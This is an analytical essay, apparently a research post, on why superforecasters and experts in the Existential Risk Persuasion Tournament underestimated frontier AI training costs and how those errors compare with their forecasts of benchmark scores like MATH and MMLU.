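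The private investment figure comes from Aigazine, an AI news site, and is the least well sourced of the three. It leaves out what companies such as Google and Meta spend from their own profits, so it misses much of the growth in AI spending. Aigazine also reports that LEAP, an expert panel that FRI set up after the XPT, expects private investment to reach $260 billion in 2030. That would be a doubling in six years, or growth of about 12% a year, which is cautious given that the panel had already seen spending rise sharply.

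Capital spending is much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. It projects that AI capital spending by all companies will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Sales of Nvidia's AI products more than quadrupled in 2023 and have since grown about 70% a year.

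Most of this money does not pay for training the best-known models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, other cloud customers, and systems such as those choosing posts and advertisements on Instagram. Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips between uses.

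Compute spending by developers is the closest of the three to what FRI asked about, but it still includes the cost of answering users' requests. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, which would be more than $6 billion in 2025.

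### How OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 budget from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research computing. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion and the total for research and training at $5 billion.

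About $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion, went to the final runs of released models, with 8% going to GPT-4.5 alone. Denain and Wu write that the other things such budgets pay for include basic research, unreleased models, experiments at various scales and synthetic training data. The $3 billion that OpenAI labelled "training" must therefore have covered much more than final runs.

The two-year assumption has a modest effect on the estimate. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the final runs' share falls to 8%. If the $1 billion was all of that year's research spending, the share rises to 12.5%. The larger uncertainty is that the documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported losses, and found it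 plausible.

Final training runs probably accounted for a larger share of computing operations than of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers wait for results or fix failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations.

The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied had much smaller budgets. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year and MiniMax spent $141 million. Applying the published shares gives about $27 million for final runs at Z.ai and $32 million at MiniMax, so Z.ai seems to have spent less on final runs despite its larger budget. The margins of error are wide, and leaving out MiniMax's video models would reverse the order, but the example shows that total spending on research computing can be a poor guide to spending on final runs.

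### Why the largest run and the total can diverge

For a single developer, the cost of the largest run is

largest run = *R* × *f* × *g*,

where *R* is spending on research computing, *f* is the fraction that goes to final runs, and *g* is the largest run's share of that fraction. For OpenAI in 2024, this is $5 billion × 0.10 × 0.8 = $400 million. A forecaster can be wrong about any of the three, and the errors can add up or cancel out.

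We can't tell from the superforecasters' $35 million what total they had in mind. The table shows the total it would imply for different beliefs about the largest run's share of the budget, *f* × *g*. The last column reverses the calculation, starting from the correct $5 billion. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Assumed share of the largest run | Total implied by $35 million | How far below $5 billion | Largest run implied by $5 billion |
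|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for GPT-4.5 | $440 million | 11 times | $400 million |
| 25% | $140 million | 36 times | $1.25 billion |
| 50% | $70 million | 71 times | $2.5 billion |

A forecaster who thought that half of the budget went into one training run would have been eleven times too low on the run's cost and 71 times too low on the total. A forecaster with the same belief who predicted OpenAI's research budget exactly would have been six times too high on the run's cost. The same mistake about how developers divide their budgets can therefore push the two forecasts in opposite directions.

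In 2025, total spending grew much faster than the cost of the largest known training run. OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled, and capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose by about 70%, but the most expensive known run, Grok 4, cost only about a fifth more than GPT-4.5. A forecast of 20% growth would have been nearly right for the largest run but far too low for either total. Developers were spending more on experiments and on serving users. One XPT team expected a shift towards many small experiments, which raises total spending without raising the cost of the largest run.

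Over a longer period, total AI investment limits the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share would grow from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

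After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world builds data centres. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so for the amount of new computing power to quadruple annually, capital spending would have to roughly triple each year (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. The typical superforecaster put the chance of world growth exceeding 15% in even one year this century at less than 3%. If the superforecasters are right about the economy, growth in training spending must eventually slow, as they predicted, though from a far higher level of spending than they expected.

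## Why the spending forecasts came out low

Each XPT team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. The rationales on questions 46 and 47 help explain why forecasts were too low by up to a factor of ten. Most of the reasons for expecting low spending described 2022 fairly well. They were a poor basis for the forecasts mainly because they concerned typical models, or the cost of repeating a known result, while FRI had asked about the most expensive run. The passages Hadshar quotes don't show how many people held each view or how much it changed their forecasts, so they are better evidence of how the teams thought than of what produced the medians.

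### The case for low spending

Some forecasters based their forecasts on the observation that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years. One team put AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind announced in 2017, in the same cost range as PaLM, from 2022. This was a fair description of published models, but both were trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders can only guess. Training compute was also growing rapidly while the cost appeared flat. PaLM's training used about eight times as many operations as GPT-3's had two years earlier.

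Another team cited a note by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, to show that the growth OpenAI had measured in 2018 could not last. By the team's calculation, that trend would have raised the cost of the largest training run to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies' total budgets. The team was right to reject that trend, but the slower trend of a threefold increase each year still fell well between $10 million and $200 billion.

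The argument about text data was the most technical. In 2022 DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate the result. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a language model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens,

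training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. One team concluded that developers would not have enough text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and that models would therefore shrink and use less compute. It expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla.

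The limit the team argued for implies a forecast far below the superforecasters' median. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the price of computing that the superforecasters predicted for 2024, that would cost $1.7 million, less than a fifth of what PaLM cost. A forecaster who predicted $35 million can't have fully believed the argument, though it may have discouraged higher forecasts.

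Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By the formula, the training data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta therefore used nearly eight times as much text as the supposed limit required. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but a model as small as Chinchilla would have needed 48 trillion tokens to reach GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times as many as Meta used two years later, so GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger than Chinchilla.

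The team also misread what DeepMind's result meant for budgets. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as an earlier model four times its size, so the result favoured smaller models for the same money and gave developers no reason to spend less. A member of another team doubted that a data shortage would last, since developers could turn to video and other material. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly argues that data may be hard to find for training runs a thousand times larger than those of 2025, but that synthetic data and material other than text should make up the shortfall.

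Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. Both improvements came, but OpenAI used the savings to train a far larger model. At estimated rental prices, a dollar bought about 2.7 times as many operations for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, yet OpenAI spent nearly five times as much on GPT-4.5. Cheaper computing reduces the cost of matching an existing model, as DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-V3, but the companies competing to build the best model had little reason to settle for that. One team expected these savings to flatten spending only after 2030. That could still happen, though at a much higher level than the team expected.

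The team was right that technology companies were cutting costs in 2022, and it named Meta and Google as examples. But both then trained models that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and the industry's annual capital spending later rose towards $1 trillion. Even in a bad year, the largest companies could easily afford training runs of that size, and a company seeking large savings would cut staff and buildings first. According to figures in Cotra's report, Facebook had more than $50 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and $35 million is less than 0.1% of that.

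Some members of one team expected little profit from larger training runs. They wondered whether researchers had been doing them to show off, in which case companies would soon stop paying for them. Status may well have been one motive, but the forecast depended on the spending stopping, and it grew instead. By 2024 companies also had a commercial motive, since OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year, roughly nine times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. OpenAI was still losing a great deal of money, so its revenue doesn't prove that the spending was wise.

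The same team noted general agreement that a training run should not last more than a few months, which might limit its cost. That premise has held up well, since GPT-4.5 probably took about four months. But a developer can also spend more by using more chips at once. Over 122 days at $2.12 an hour, each chip costs about $6,200, so the superforecasters' $35 million would pay for about 5,600 chips. OpenAI probably used about 63,000. The team had also named data centre size as a possible limit, but companies were about to build larger data centres.

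The team also suggested that developers might later build systems from many separately trained parts, so that total spending could rise sharply while each experiment stayed small. This was half right, since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, but the largest of them was still far above the forecast. The team was writing about a later period, so its idea is more relevant to the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 than to the one for 2024. But because FRI asked for the highest cost up to each date, the change could have kept that figure low only if it had happened before anyone trained a model as expensive as GPT-4.5.

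### The case for high spending

The teams recorded better arguments for higher forecasts. One noted that wealthy companies were competing strongly to develop and sell AI products. Another expected revenue to pay for more expensive projects as AI became useful. Both things happened. Epoch AI finds that AI developers' revenue has been tripling each year. If a developer spends a constant share of that revenue on its largest training run, the cost of that run will also triple each year.

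These arguments had little effect on the forecasts. The team that wrote about revenue had a median forecast of only $25 million for 2024, and its argument supported the members who forecast more. Competition and revenue are reasons to expect growth, but by themselves they don't give forecasters a figure to start from, unlike the statement that "costs have been about $10 million".

Some of the higher forecasts came from asking what companies could afford, most clearly in Cotra's 2020 report. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and the market value of large technology companies was about ten times their cash. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that could transform the economy, and so estimated that spending on computing for a final training run would reach $100 billion by 2040. Over the longer term, Cotra capped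 spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, based on a comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. This method makes forecasters consider amounts that nobody has yet spent, but it can give estimates that are too high, since a company may not want to spend all that it could. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was too high by a factor of two or three.

Private companies' spending passed the median forecasts without two other developments that forecasters had given as reasons to expect high spending. One team thought governments might launch a public project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, perhaps because of rivalry between the United States and China. The same team mentioned a member who entered astronomical figures because AI might set off an economic explosion. Those figures barely affected the published results, which are medians.

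### Outdated prices on question 47

The failure on question 47 has a simpler cause. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date and percentile. Many had relied only on a Wikipedia article that FRI had cited in the question description. The article, though recently updated, left out Nvidia's specialised AI hardware, such as the H100. The team found that most forecasters had started from obsolete prices and so predicted future prices worse than those already available.

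The team thought this fully explained the wide spread in its members' forecasts for 2024. A forecast two years ahead should have been a simple extension of current prices, leaving little to disagree about. A second team complained of a small pool of forecasters, few arguments and erroneous inputs. Only one team gave a count, so the share of bad data across the tournament may differ from five in eight. Still, every participant had the same question description.

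Some arguments on question 47 were also about the wrong costs or the wrong period. One rationale cited electricity, data centres and scientists' salaries as the biggest costs, but none of these affect a chip's retail price. Others cited a possible war over Taiwan, physical limits on chip manufacture and shortages of rare materials. These risks were worth considering for 2050, but they could hardly justify a 2024 forecast above the current price.

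The teams had better information about the trend than about the starting price. In one rationale, the historical improvement was a factor of ten every decade, or 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is the same rate that Epoch AI found for the best chips. A forecaster who applied that rate to an obsolete price would still be wrong in 2024. This fits the results, since the superforecasters' range for the rate of improvement looks reasonable but their price for 2024 does not.

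### Hidden information

Bad price data can't explain the low spending forecasts, since a forecaster who believes computing is expensive should, if anything, expect a large run to cost more. The most obvious explanation, which Hadshar mentions, is that GPT-4 had already cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, but its cost was still secret when the tournament closed.

To see how much this explains, suppose the forecasters had known GPT-4's rental cost, about $71 million in 2021 dollars, and had expected the same proportional growth. Several teams took $10 million as the current cost. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 3.5 times that figure, and the experts' was six times.

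| Forecast | Published median | Same growth, starting from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 | $35 million | $249 million |
| Experts, 2024 | $60 million | $426 million |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | $100 million | $710 million |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | $300 million | $2.1 billion |

GPT-4.5 cost about $345 million in 2021 dollars, so both corrected forecasts for 2024 would have been close, with the superforecasters a little low and the experts a little high. On this calculation, secrecy accounts for most of the 2024 error. This may overstate the effect of secrecy, because forecasters who knew that costs had just jumped sevenfold might have expected less growth afterwards.

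The correction helps the later forecasts less. Grok 4 had cost about $410 million in 2021 dollars to train by July 2025. The corrected 2030 forecast would be right only if the record training cost grew by about 11% a year from there. If costs again grew 2.4-fold a year, as they did over the longer period Cottier and colleagues studied, they would pass the corrected 2050 forecast in 2027. Forecasters may have started from the wrong figure because information about one model was secret, but that doesn't explain why they expected spending to grow only threefold in the twenty years after 2030.

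If secrecy was the main problem, people who forecast after GPT-4's release should have done much better. Metaculus opened its question on the most expensive training run in June 2023, three months after the release. For the year that resolved at $178 million, the median forecast was about $128 million, too low by a factor of 1.4, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the question had just 25 forecasters, and they were predicting over a shorter period than the XPT participants. If the resolved year was 2024, their median was still less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

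### A modest multiplier instead of a growth rate

One team reported that its members split mainly over how to forecast question 46. The lower forecasts, including the team's median, were based on the cost of current projects times a modest multiplier. Members with higher forecasts followed Cotra in expecting fast growth up to some limit, such as company budgets or a share of GDP. Hadshar found that many XPT forecasters used the first approach.

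The superforecasters' medians look like the result of this approach.

| Period | Change in the median | Multiplier | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (PaLM) to end of 2024 | $10 million to $35 million | 3.5 | 59% |
| End of 2024 to end of 2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 2.9 | 19% |
| End of 2030 to end of 2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 3.0 | 6% |

Forecast spending roughly triples in each period, although the periods last less than three years, six years and twenty years. Forecasting from growth rates would have given very different numbers. If growth had slowed to a quarter of its historical rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, spending would still have grown about 33% a year, rising about fivefold in six years and about 280-fold in twenty.

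Unlike secrecy, this explanation also covers the 2030 and 2050 medians. It fits the wider results of the tournament too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 resolved questions, the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But it found no evidence that even the medians beat a simple extension of the trend.

Some participants sincerely believed that growth would soon end, which could also have produced medians like these. One superforecaster later recalled that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The individual forecasts that FRI has released could help distinguish this explanation from the use of multipliers. People who expected a ceiling should have entered similar amounts for 2030 and 2050, while people who used multipliers should have entered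 similar ratios between successive dates, however many years apart they were. The published medians fit multipliers better, but medians can show a pattern that few individuals followed.

The forecasters neglected trends only in some cases. On question 48, many extended the published rate of improvement, whereas on question 46 the best-known growth rate no longer held. The superforecasters also expected more progress than occurred in some other technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the true figure. They also expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. A general reluctance to predict change would have produced the opposite errors.

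### Conformity

Discussion led the experts to lower their spending forecasts and the superforecasters to raise theirs. The outcome was above both groups' medians, so the experts' forecast became less accurate and the superforecasters' slightly more accurate. One reader of FRI's charts suspected groupthink, in which participants deferred to superforecasters because of their track record.

Conformity can explain at most part of the experts' error, and it can't explain why the superforecasters' forecasts were too low before they had talked to anyone. The same reader thought that even the experts' first forecasts looked too low, and the two groups' final medians remained far apart.

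Evidence from other questions suggests there was no general pull towards agreement. Neither group persuaded the other much on the major risks. On two questions about when advanced AI would arrive, Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of forecasts fell by 38% and 42% among superforecasters but rose by 35% and 207% among AI experts. If the AI experts had been giving in to the group, their forecasts should have moved closer together. But only nine of them answered the first question and five the second, and one person's change of mind can easily triple the spread among five people. The narrower spread among superforecasters fits conformity better, though sharing information also tends to make people agree more.

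The experts' median spending forecast could have fallen without any expert changing their mind. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, and the median would have fallen if those with high forecasts were more likely to leave. Comparing first and last forecasts from only the experts who made both would test this. If those experts did lower their forecasts, the next check is whether they moved towards their own team's median, as they would if they were conforming, or by similar amounts in every team, as they would if the arguments about data and budgets had convinced them.

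### Too few AI experts

FRI's full report counts 32 AI specialists among the experts, but only 5 to 7 of them answered each question on spending and efficiency. With more specialists answering, someone might have noticed that the chip prices were outdated, or known that the Chinchilla result did not imply smaller budgets. Someone from a leading laboratory might even have known roughly what GPT-4 cost, though they probably would not have been free to tell the team.

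If the forecasts were low mainly because few AI specialists answered, those who did should have been much closer to the outcome than everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published their forecasts separately, but there were too few of them for a strong comparison. The available evidence suggests that having more specialists would have made only a small difference. About two thirds of the whole expert group worked on AI or on existential risk in general, and the group's forecast was still too low by a factor of nearly six. Across the 38 resolved questions, FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Epoch AI had specialist knowledge, and its projection in 2023 was also well below what GPT-4.5 went on to cost.

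Lack of time may have mattered more than lack of specialists. The tournament had 59 numbered questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. The price of an H100 was public, so an hour of checking would probably have corrected an error about it. More time would not necessarily have brought the two sides together. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, described a later project in which 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. He said they came to understand each other's arguments and still barely converged. However, they were debating the risk of catastrophe over many decades, which cannot be looked up like the price of a chip.

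## Whether inputs were forecast better or worse than benchmark results

The XPT forecasters did worse on training cost than on AI benchmarks if GPT-4.5 counts as the largest run of 2024, but better if we include only runs with a disclosed cost or compute figure. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. FRI also asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

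An error in dollars is hard to compare directly with an error in a test score. The superforecasters' median for training cost was too low by a factor of about ten, but nobody could miss the MATH benchmark score by that much, because the best model already scored 50% in the summer of 2022 and the score could at most double. Three measures work for both kinds of forecast: the probability forecasters gave to what happened, how early the outcome reached their median, and whether extending the trend would have done better.

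### The probability given to what happened

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. They are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. The right-hand column covers only experts forecasting in their own field, but the expert forecasts of training cost come from specialists of every kind. The superforecasters' forecasts are therefore better for comparing cost with benchmarks.

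For a forecaster who judges uncertainty well, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so a single figure of 9.3% is unremarkable. The superforecasters' four figures were all 20.1% or lower, which is harder to attribute to chance. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of four figures that low would be 0.201⁴, or about 0.2%. For the AI experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, it would be 3.6%. But the outcomes were not independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all these tests. If they always moved together, the chances would be 20% and 44%. The true chances are somewhere between these extremes, so the results are good evidence that the superforecasters were biased, but weak evidence that the AI experts were.

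The AI experts did better on all four questions, but this doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Climate experts also expected faster change in their own field than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the price of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, less than half the actual price and a dollar below the superforecasters' median. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

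GPT-4.5's training cost was far above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so they gave a cost that high less than a 5% chance. The experts probably did too, unless their range was much wider. Both groups therefore probably considered that cost less likely than any of the three written benchmark results, though the superforecasters may have considered Olympiad gold, at 2.3%, less likely still. If the cost question is scored on Llama 3.1 405B instead, the superforecasters gave a cost at least that high about a 26% chance, and the experts gave it more than 50%, since their median was above it.

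This yardstick ignores the size of a miss. Costs of $80 million and $345 million would both fall in the superforecasters' top 5%. On a test, a result that was given a very low probability can still be a small miss, because scores stop at 100%. If a forecaster's 95th percentile is a score of 95%, the result can exceed it by at most five points.

### How early the outcome arrived

By August 2022, GPT-4's training cost had exceeded the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, 28 months before the deadline. Measured by estimated rental cost, it had also exceeded the experts' median, though by less than the margin of error. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded both groups' medians for 2030 in the summer of 2024, about six and a half years early. If only Llama 3.1 405B and other runs with similar disclosures count, training cost exceeded the superforecasters' 2024 median about five months early and did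 not reach the experts' median by the deadline.

Benchmark scores also rose faster than forecast, but by a smaller margin. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had been commissioning forecasts of MATH and MMLU since 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the XPT's forecasts with the scores reached by mid-2023. On MATH, the AI experts' median for the end of 2024 was 80%. The record was still below that in June 2023, at 69.6%, so models passed the median at most 18 months early. On MMLU, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was almost certainly above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, 21 months later.

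Benchmark results can also be disputed. A paper from August 2023 reported 84.3% on MATH by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether this should count, since the people who took the test for comparison had no calculators. Counting it or not makes little difference to the timing for the AI experts' forecast, because the deadline was still 16 months away. The result of the cost forecast, however, depends almost entirely on whether unreleased models count.

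Measuring a forecast's error in years can exaggerate it when forecasters expect slow growth. The superforecasters expected spending to triple between 2030 and 2050, so spending three times their median in 2030 would count as twenty years early. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, tripling takes about 15 months. FRI also asked about training cost as far ahead as 2050, but about MATH and MMLU only up to 2030, so no benchmark result could count as decades early.

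### Forecasters against the trend

Extending the historical growth in training costs from $10 million in April 2022 gives about $210 million for the end of 2024, much closer to GPT-4.5's cost than either group's median. Epoch AI's 95% interval for growth in the cost of frontier models is 2.0-fold to 3.1-fold a year. Even the low end gives $65 million, slightly closer than the experts' $60 million and clearly closer than the superforecasters' $35 million. If the forecasts are scored against Llama's cost instead, both groups' medians are much more accurate than the $210 million forecast.

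Test scores are better extrapolated as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Odds have no upper limit, whereas a straight line through the scores soon passes 100%. The best MMLU score rose from 44% in September 2020 to 68% in June 2022, so the odds rose from 0.79 to 2.1. If the odds kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach about 8.6 by the end of 2024, which is a score of about 90%.

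The actual score was probably close to that. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 90.2% for the end of 2024 and gave about a 50% chance that the score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been near 90%. The superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a 7.2% chance, which puts it close to their 95th percentile, so the actual score must have been near 90% too. The trend therefore predicted MMLU better than the superforecasters' median did.

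Extrapolating the trend on MATH gave too high a score. The record rose from 7% in January 2021 to 50% in June 2022, and the same growth in odds would have taken it to 99% by the end of 2024. The AI experts' median forecast was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the outcome a 21.4% chance, so it must have been between those two scores. Their median was too low by roughly as much as the trend was too high. Both trends rest on only two scores each, and most of the rise on MATH came from a single model, so this is weak evidence about how well a careful extrapolation would have done.

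In FRI's results for all 38 questions, even the median forecasts also did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Participants still forecast much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

### The comparison

| Yardstick | Benchmarks | Training cost, if GPT-4.5 counts | Training cost, disclosed runs only |
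|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the outcome: superforecasters | 9.7% on average | under 5% | about 26% |
| Probability given to the outcome: experts | 24.6% on average | probably under 5% | over 50% |
| How early the outcome passed the 2024 median: superforecasters | 21 months (MMLU) | 28 months | 5 months |
| How early the outcome passed the 2024 median: experts | at most 18 months (MATH) | 28 months | not by the deadline |
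| Closer to the outcome: superforecasters or trend | trend (MMLU) | trend | superforecasters |
| Closer to the outcome: experts or trend | roughly even (MATH) | trend | experts |

Training cost was probably forecast worse than benchmark results, because the rules of Question 46 favour including GPT-4.5. With that model included, the cost forecasts were worse on probability and timing, and no better relative to the trend. Excluding it would make them better on all three measures.

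Some of the difference arises because test scores can't exceed 100%. Training cost rose by 1.54 orders of magnitude between PaLM and GPT-4.5. The superforecasters' median forecast covered 35% of that rise and the experts' covered 51%. On MATH, the AI experts expected a rise from 50% to 80%, and the score ended no higher than about 95%, so they predicted at least two thirds of the rise in percentage points. In terms of the odds of a correct answer, they expected a rise from 1 to 4, and the outcome was at most about 19. On a logarithmic scale, they may have predicted as little as 47% of that rise, slightly less than the experts' 51% on cost.

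The comparison also uses four benchmark questions but only one question about cost. The other input forecasts can't add much. The superforecasters were too pessimistic about the price of computing, but the size of their error depends on the conversion, and nobody seems to have continued the measurements needed to score training efficiency. One large miss on spending could be chance, and it is weak evidence of how the same people would do on ten questions about inputs.

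### GPT-4 and both kinds of error

GPT-4 accounts for part of the error on both cost and benchmarks, so the two errors are not independent evidence. Before the XPT ended, GPT-4 had already cost about twice the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. Its MMLU score of 86.4% was almost certainly above their median for that benchmark too. Their 95th percentile was near 90%, so a median of 86% or more would have been at most about four points lower, which is unlikely given that the best score had recently been 68%. Researchers also used a version of GPT-4 to set the 2023 MATH record of 69.6%.

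At least one person who entered both the XPT and Steinhardt's contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind knew GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did. This person, who commented on Steinhardt's post, skipped the MMLU question and others for that reason. Another commenter argued that anyone bound by a confidentiality agreement must do the same. Abstaining is fair to the company that shared the secret, but it removes the best-informed people from the questions on which they could help most.

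Knowing about GPT-4 would have helped more in forecasting the benchmark than the cost. A forecast that MMLU scores would stay at GPT-4's level would have been off by about four points at the end of 2024, because the score had little room left to rise. OpenAI still had room to increase its spending, so assuming no growth in training cost would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of nearly five.

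Secrecy does not fully excuse the MMLU forecast because, as with training cost, an outsider in 2022 could have made a much better one without knowing about GPT-4. In July 2022, using public information, Steinhardt gave about a one in three chance that the MMLU record would exceed 86.4% within a year, and named larger models as the most likely cause. The Metaculus forecasters were slightly more optimistic and slightly more accurate. Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts third, the XPT superforecasters fourth and the Hypermind forecasters last.

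The superforecasters also missed public information. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH at the end of 2024 was 55%. Google had just announced Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. Initial forecasts were due at about the same time, so some superforecasters may not have seen the news. They raised their forecasts later, but the forecasters who used obsolete chip prices on Question 47 apparently did not.

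### Whether correct spending forecasts would have helped

Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a forecaster who underestimates spending might also underestimate test scores. Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that XPT forecasters could be surprised again because their spending forecasts were low and much larger training runs would probably bring another leap in ability.

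The size of the effect on MMLU can be estimated. In a comment under *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a post on LessWrong, a reader compared the training compute of three models with the share of MMLU questions they got wrong. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, used 1.32 × 10²¹ FLOP and got 72.1% wrong. GPT-3.5 used 3.14 × 10²³ and got 30% wrong. GPT-4 used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and got 13.6% wrong. If the share of wrong answers falls as a fixed power of compute, then

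share wrong = 30% × (compute / 3.14 × 10²³)^(−0.16),

where the comparison between RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 gives the exponent. For GPT-4, the formula predicts 16% wrong, or a score of 84%, only two points below the real one.

The formula gives a score of 85% for the superforecasters' implied largest run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 90% for GPT-4.5's estimated 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Correcting the compute forecast would therefore have added about five points. If a superforecaster's median for MMLU was 80%, for example, the low compute forecast would explain half of the ten-point shortfall, and expecting too low a score for a given amount of compute would explain the rest.

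This calculation overstates the case that spending was the problem. RoBERTa scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score is a poor starting point for a trend. The 90% for GPT-4.5 matches the outcome, but OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5 by the end of 2024. Other models must have set the published record, probably with much less compute, and better training methods and data must have made up the difference. A forecaster who used this formula with the right spending figure would therefore have reached roughly the right score for the wrong reason.

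Spending explains even less of the progress on MATH. Minerva gained more than 40 points without a larger pretraining run, because it was built on PaLM, which Google had already trained. Steinhardt also broke down the next gain, the roughly 18 points between Minerva and the version of GPT-4 that set the 2023 record.

| Source of the gain on MATH, by Steinhardt's estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| A larger model | +5 |
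| A better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Further training on worked solutions set out step by step | +8 |
| Less training on specifically mathematical text | −1 |

The first three rows, which total 11 points, involve the original training run, and a forecaster who expected more spending might have anticipated some of those gains. The largest single gain came from a cheap extra step. These numbers are one researcher's guesses about a model whose details OpenAI kept secret, but even if they are off by several points, forecasting the budget correctly would not have been enough to predict the benchmark result.

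Olympiad gold is the hardest result to attribute to spending. By 2025, developers were getting large gains in mathematics by training models to reason at length before answering. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024. GPT-5 also had a smaller final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Cotra was right that more surprises were coming, but the size of the largest training run was only one of their causes.

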